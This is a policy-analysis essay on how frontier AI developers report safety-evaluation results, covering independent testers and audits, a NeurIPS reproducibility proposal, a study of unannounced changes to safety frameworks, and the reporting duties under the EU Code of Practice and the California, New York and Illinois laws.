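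Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify what developers say about safety. They want governments to require independent audits when buying AI systems, especially for health and defence, and to insist that suppliers have explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers could use the upper limit of a confidence interval when setting premiums. But the need for such measures suggests that companies don't yet gain enough from a reputation for careful reporting alone.

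### Outside testers and auditors

A developer has less control over how its results look if an outside tester publishes separately. SecureBio's principles for its assessments build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, of which it is a member. Where disclosure is safe, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody can take its findings out of context. The company can read the text first and mark confidential business information for removal, but it can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions and whether the company paid for the work.

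Other principles protect the tests. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on the private tasks with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them.

The principles include a commitment to give readers enough detail to interpret the results, but they don't mention confidence intervals or the number of questions, so SecureBio could follow them fully and still publish a score without either. They are also voluntary, like the standards for developers, although an independent tester has less reason than a developer does to make a model look good.

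Most outside testers depend on the access the developer grants. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They propose audits in which independent experts check the company's claims against confidential material. An auditor with the raw results could verify an uncertainty interval, or calculate a missing one, without publishing the test questions.

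The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims. The first matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

Auditors who depend on a company's fees have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and call for other ways of paying auditors and a body to audit them. Some of their paper's many contributors work for organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would probably get more work if governments adopted the paper's proposals.

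### A proposal for NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) want the conference to act as an editor for AI developers, who have none. Their May 2026 proposal covers papers that claim a highly capable model is safe enough, below a threshold of concern or adequately protected against misuse. Authors would have to list every such claim, the evidence for it and the exact system they tested. A new checklist question would ask whether all numerical safety claims have confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty. Reviewers would flag scores reported without one and recommend a revision.

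The proposal limits what authors may conclude from evidence they keep secret.

| Access to the evidence | Who could check the claim | What the claim could support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

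This would change the incentives, because a company could still keep its evidence secret but could no longer say in the paper that the evidence shows a model is below a threshold.

NeurIPS would start with the checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would examine confidential evidence for at most five papers per cycle. In the third year, NeurIPS would introduce penalties, the most severe being rejection without review for authors who claimed in bad faith that they needed confidentiality.

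In an invented example of what authors would submit, one claim is that a training method raised refusals on a public test from 71% to 94%, a gain of 23 percentage points with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 26.7. This claim reports the effect size and its uncertainty together, which STREAM doesn't require. Another claim, about a private test on weapons, gives the number of prompts (2,400) but omits the score and interval, although publishing them wouldn't help an attacker.

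Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to five objections. One is that safety evidence is too dangerous to release, and they answer that a panel can examine it confidentially. Critics might reply that the panel could leak or be influenced by the companies it reviews, so the proposal would admit only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, and would bar members from reviewing work by anyone they had collaborated with in the past five years. Another objection is that tests rarely match real use. The proposal would require authors to describe the mismatch, which would not remove it but would let readers take it into account.

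The remaining two objections are harder to answer. One is that companies don't need a conference's approval to influence governments, and the other is that stricter rules might drive them to publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of research papers, but companies release their models with reports that no conference reviews. The rule would affect those reports only indirectly, for example if a team that had calculated intervals for a paper reused them in a model report.

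### Commitments that change without notice

Developers can drop a reporting practice after adopting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how openly companies change their safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test for dangerous capabilities and say what they will do about the results. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who had to act, or what the company would disclose.

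Zhu then checked whether readers could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The strict test required the account to reveal both the change and its direction, while the lenient test required only a mention of the kind of commitment that had changed. Companies published an account for eight of the revisions. xAI made the other four and published no accounts.

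| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes the account did not identify, strict reading | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Material changes the account did not identify, lenient reading | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Weakened commitments not identified, strict reading | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthened commitments not identified, strict reading | 28 of 54 | 52% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 | 75% |

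Changes to commitments about evidence, such as which tests a company will run and what it will disclose, were identified slightly more often than other changes, but 61% were still unidentified on the strict reading. In one case, Google DeepMind had partly defined a threshold with an example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number, readers can't check whether the interval for a test result lies above or below the threshold.

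Anthropic published marked-up texts showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. On the strict reading, its account of that revision did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakenings were 48% of all material changes.

Changelogs left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones, by 18 percentage points, with a simple 95% interval from about 3 to 33. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because changes within one revision are related, but the gap had the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. Of the two explanations Zhu considers, the gap fits better with the idea that organisations advertise improvements and say less about what they have loosened. If changelog writers just didn't know about every edit, they should have missed strengthened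 and weakened commitments about equally often. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since staff may just be enthusiastic about their new measures.

The study's main weakness is that only Zhu checked the classifications by hand. Claude models made the first pass and ran the reliability checks, so Anthropic's models helped assess Anthropic's own frameworks. Their classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly, which affects the strict figures more than the lenient ones.

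Zhu excluded model reports, so the study doesn't show how often companies abandon reporting practices. But a company could remove a promise to follow STREAM from its framework as quietly as companies have removed other commitments. Anyone who audits a model report against such a promise should therefore keep a copy of the framework that applied when the report came out.

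## What laws and binding codes require of evaluation reports

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers report on their safety tests. The EU's code and the California and New York statutes don't expressly require confidence intervals or effect sizes, and lawyers' accounts of the Illinois law mention no such requirement. But each law could indirectly make a voluntary reporting standard binding.

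### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter is for developers with duties under Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs write that they expected only about 5 to 15 developers to have these duties.

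Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only months old, so there has been little time to learn from cases how strictly the Commission will judge the statistics in a report.

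Developers that sign the Code must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, normally by the time they release the model. The report must include every test result relevant to the model's most serious risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. It must also describe elicitation and compare the scores with human baselines, where these apply, and with other versions of the model. The developer doesn't have to give the uncertainty of the differences between scores.

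The developer must also list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for accepting the risk. STREAM has a similar criterion on falsification, which none of the three public reports in Reed and colleagues' audit met.

For each relevant test, the AI Office gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples can reveal a badly flawed test but will probably miss an occasional fault. If an automated grader misgraded 10% of the answers, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples included an error. Even if all five were graded correctly, the grader's true error rate could be as high as 45% (the exact one-sided 95% bound). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 59 samples with no grading errors would lower that bound to 5%.

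### Statistics as optional examples

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have three qualities. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free from serious methodological errors. External validity means the results are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

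The Code's glossary gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate internal validity, such as large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs, and reports of how well human graders agreed. These are only suggestions, because the list begins with "e.g." They would be compulsory if it began with "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. The chapter never mentions confidence intervals or standard errors.

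Uncertainty matters most in a rule that lets developers skip much of the process for a new model if it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error.

Suppose both models answer 70% of the same 200 questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.5 between their question scores. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 points, so the new model could still be more capable despite the tie. To rule that out at the usual level of confidence, the new model would have to score about six points lower than the old one. The Code lets developers disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, but a developer that never calculated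 the interval couldn't tell whether the gain was minor.

### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the model report with only the redactions that national security laws require, but the public may see much less. A developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results. The developer can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Models that qualify for the exemption don't need a published summary.

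A developer could therefore give the AI Office an interval for every score and publish none of them. Auditors who read only public reports, as Reed and colleagues did, would miss the improvement. But some companies publish far more than the Code requires, as Google did for Gemini 4 Argon.

The Act's duties began in the same month that STREAM appeared, so it is harder to credit STREAM with any later improvement in reporting. The proposed comparison between biological and cybersecurity tests would help separate the two effects, because the Code, unlike STREAM, covers both.

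### Summaries under the state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the Illinois law is nearly identical to these two apart from its audit provisions, and that OpenAI has endorsed this approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. Gaps in these laws could therefore spread to other states.

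California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also summarize the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can do this in a system card.

These summaries could contain very little detail. For example, a company might write: "We tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. It scored below our threshold. An outside organisation ran one of the four tests. We applied the safeguards in our framework." This seems to cover all four subjects without giving a score, a sample size or an interval. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures but doesn't require it. A California State Assembly committee acknowledged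 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

The New York text, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), has a more ambitious aim. Its findings state that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary because some developers' information is neither consistent nor sufficient. But it requires the same kinds of summary as California's and sets no standard format, so two companies could comply with reports that readers could not compare.

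An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to require sample sizes and confidence intervals without a new statute.

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition might apply to a company that reported "no significant uplift" from a trial too small to detect a large effect. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could argue that leaving out the confidence interval was reasonable because its competitors do the same. That defence would be weaker if most developers reported intervals.

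The duty to publish applies only when a company deploys a model. If a company uses a powerful model only internally, state officials receive regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use, but the public may see no test results. New York exempts these summaries from its public records law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". The objection is stronger when the published summary gives readers too little information to check the company's conclusion.

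### Audits in Illinois

Illinois adds an annual independent audit from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to a state agency and the attorney general.

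An auditor checks whether a company has met its duties, so if the law requires only a summary of results, leaving out confidence intervals is not a deviation. The auditor could still recommend adding them, and that recommendation might appear in the published copy.

The scope of the audit is also open to interpretation. Levi and colleagues describe it as covering compliance with the whole law, as does Cooley (2026), another law firm. DLA Piper (2026) describes it more narrowly, as covering the provisions on the company's safety framework. On that reading, an auditor might never examine the published summary of test results.

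A voluntary accord that the White House and leading AI companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, alongside internal controls. Companies that break it face no legal penalty. If the auditors focus on those controls, they will check whether a company follows its own procedures, and a model report could pass even if it gives scores without uncertainty estimates.

The next table compares the four legal regimes. California's maximum penalty comes from BillTrack50, a service that summarises bills.

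| Law | Who must report | Who receives the information | Uncertainty and effect size | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers that sign the Code | Developers of the most advanced models | AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary | Significance and power are optional examples; comparisons with baselines required where applicable | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
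| California SB 53 | Large developers | The public, in summary | No requirement | Attorney general | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | The public, in summary | No requirement, but a state office can add reporting rules | State office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | The public, in summary; state officials also receive the audit report | None mentioned in the law firms' accounts | Independent auditor and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

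### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A company can make a standard binding on itself by committing to it in its published safety framework. California and New York require large developers to comply with their frameworks, and New York can fine them if they don't. If a framework committed a company to reporting biological tests according to STREAM, leaving out an interval could be a violation. In Illinois, the auditor would have to explain the deviation in a report that the company must publish, at least in redacted form.

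These laws also make it harder for a company to withdraw such a promise quietly. Zhu found that companies often changed their frameworks without identifying the changes in their own accounts. California and New York now require a company to publish its new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

But a duty to keep specific promises gives companies a reason not to make them. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by showing where a company's practice departs from its policies, and that the findings could become evidence in court. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise "rigorous evaluation" instead of a 95% interval for every score. The state laws require frameworks to describe the company's approach to incorporating national and international standards, but they don't specify which standards or require the company to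 adopt any.

A code can also name a voluntary document directly, as the EU's Code does for cybersecurity. Signatories must describe how far their protections align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives a RAND report on securing AI models as an example. Developers don't have to follow RAND's advice, but one that ignores it may have to explain its alternative. The Code names no such document for reporting test results.

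General phrases such as "best practice" can have a similar effect. The Code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art". It defines that as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what developers themselves accept as best. If most leading companies began to report labelled intervals, the AI Office would have a stronger case against one that didn't. But the benchmark for best practice stays low as long as companies all neglect uncertainty.

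A government department could also make STREAM's criteria binding by contract, buying a model only if the developer's report met them. A false claim to have met them would then be a breach of contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend using public purchasing this way to require audits. Legislators can also give legal effect to a voluntary agreement. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from SB 315, proposed to treat a developer as meeting certain duties if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act.

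STREAM and the NIST draft have made little progress along these routes. Neither is mentioned in the Code, the California and New York statutes, or the two law firms' accounts of the whole Illinois law. The Code could not have cited them because it came out in July 2025, a month before STREAM and six months before the NIST draft. Its chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, when the EU could add a reference.

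The NIST draft has come closer to carrying legal weight. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the draft in its guidance for outside testers, which also directs readers to Appendix 3 of the Code. The guidance has no section on analysing results, but its advice on debugging recommends that evaluators report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. The EU and the United States both belong to the network, but its guidance is not binding. The Code mentions the network, under its former name, as a possible source of information about risks, and only if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose. To give the guidance on uncertainty legal weight, the AI Office would have to do more than make that endorsement.

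### Whether the law should require statistics

The main argument for leaving statistical detail out of the law is that the science of evaluating AI models is young. The Code states that the best methods are still evolving, and its glossary notes that ways of demonstrating internal validity differ between risks and kinds of test. A statute written in 2023 for multiple-choice tests would be a poor fit for today's tests of agents. Statutes are also much harder to revise than researchers' checklists.

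A statistical rule could also encourage token compliance. If the law required only a 95% confidence interval for every score, a developer could comply by reporting the zero-width interval that the usual formula gives after a test with no failures, or a narrow one that accounts only for variation between runs. Readers might trust a score with such an interval more than a bare score because the interval looks rigorous.

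These objections are stronger against rules that set a threshold effect size than against rules that require developers to report uncertainty. Nobody yet knows how much uplift should count as dangerous, so it would be premature to fix a threshold in a statute. But there are long-established methods for measuring the uncertainty of a score, and they work whatever the questions are about.

A narrow legal duty could avoid most of these problems. For any score that supports a safety decision, the developer would have to report the number of items and runs, the uncertainty and how it was calculated, and whether the interval applies only to those items or also to similar ones. If the developer relied on a difference between two scores, it would have to report the size of that difference and its interval. A developer that couldn't provide one of these figures would have to explain why. This duty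 would leave researchers free to design new tests and choose better methods, and it would expose both of the misleading intervals above.

Legislators wouldn't need to write the details into a statute, because New York's office could set them by regulation and the AI Office could issue guidance on how to demonstrate internal validity. Someone would still have to read the reports and insist on corrections, since many sponsors of US clinical trials missed a clear legal deadline when regulators did little to enforce it.
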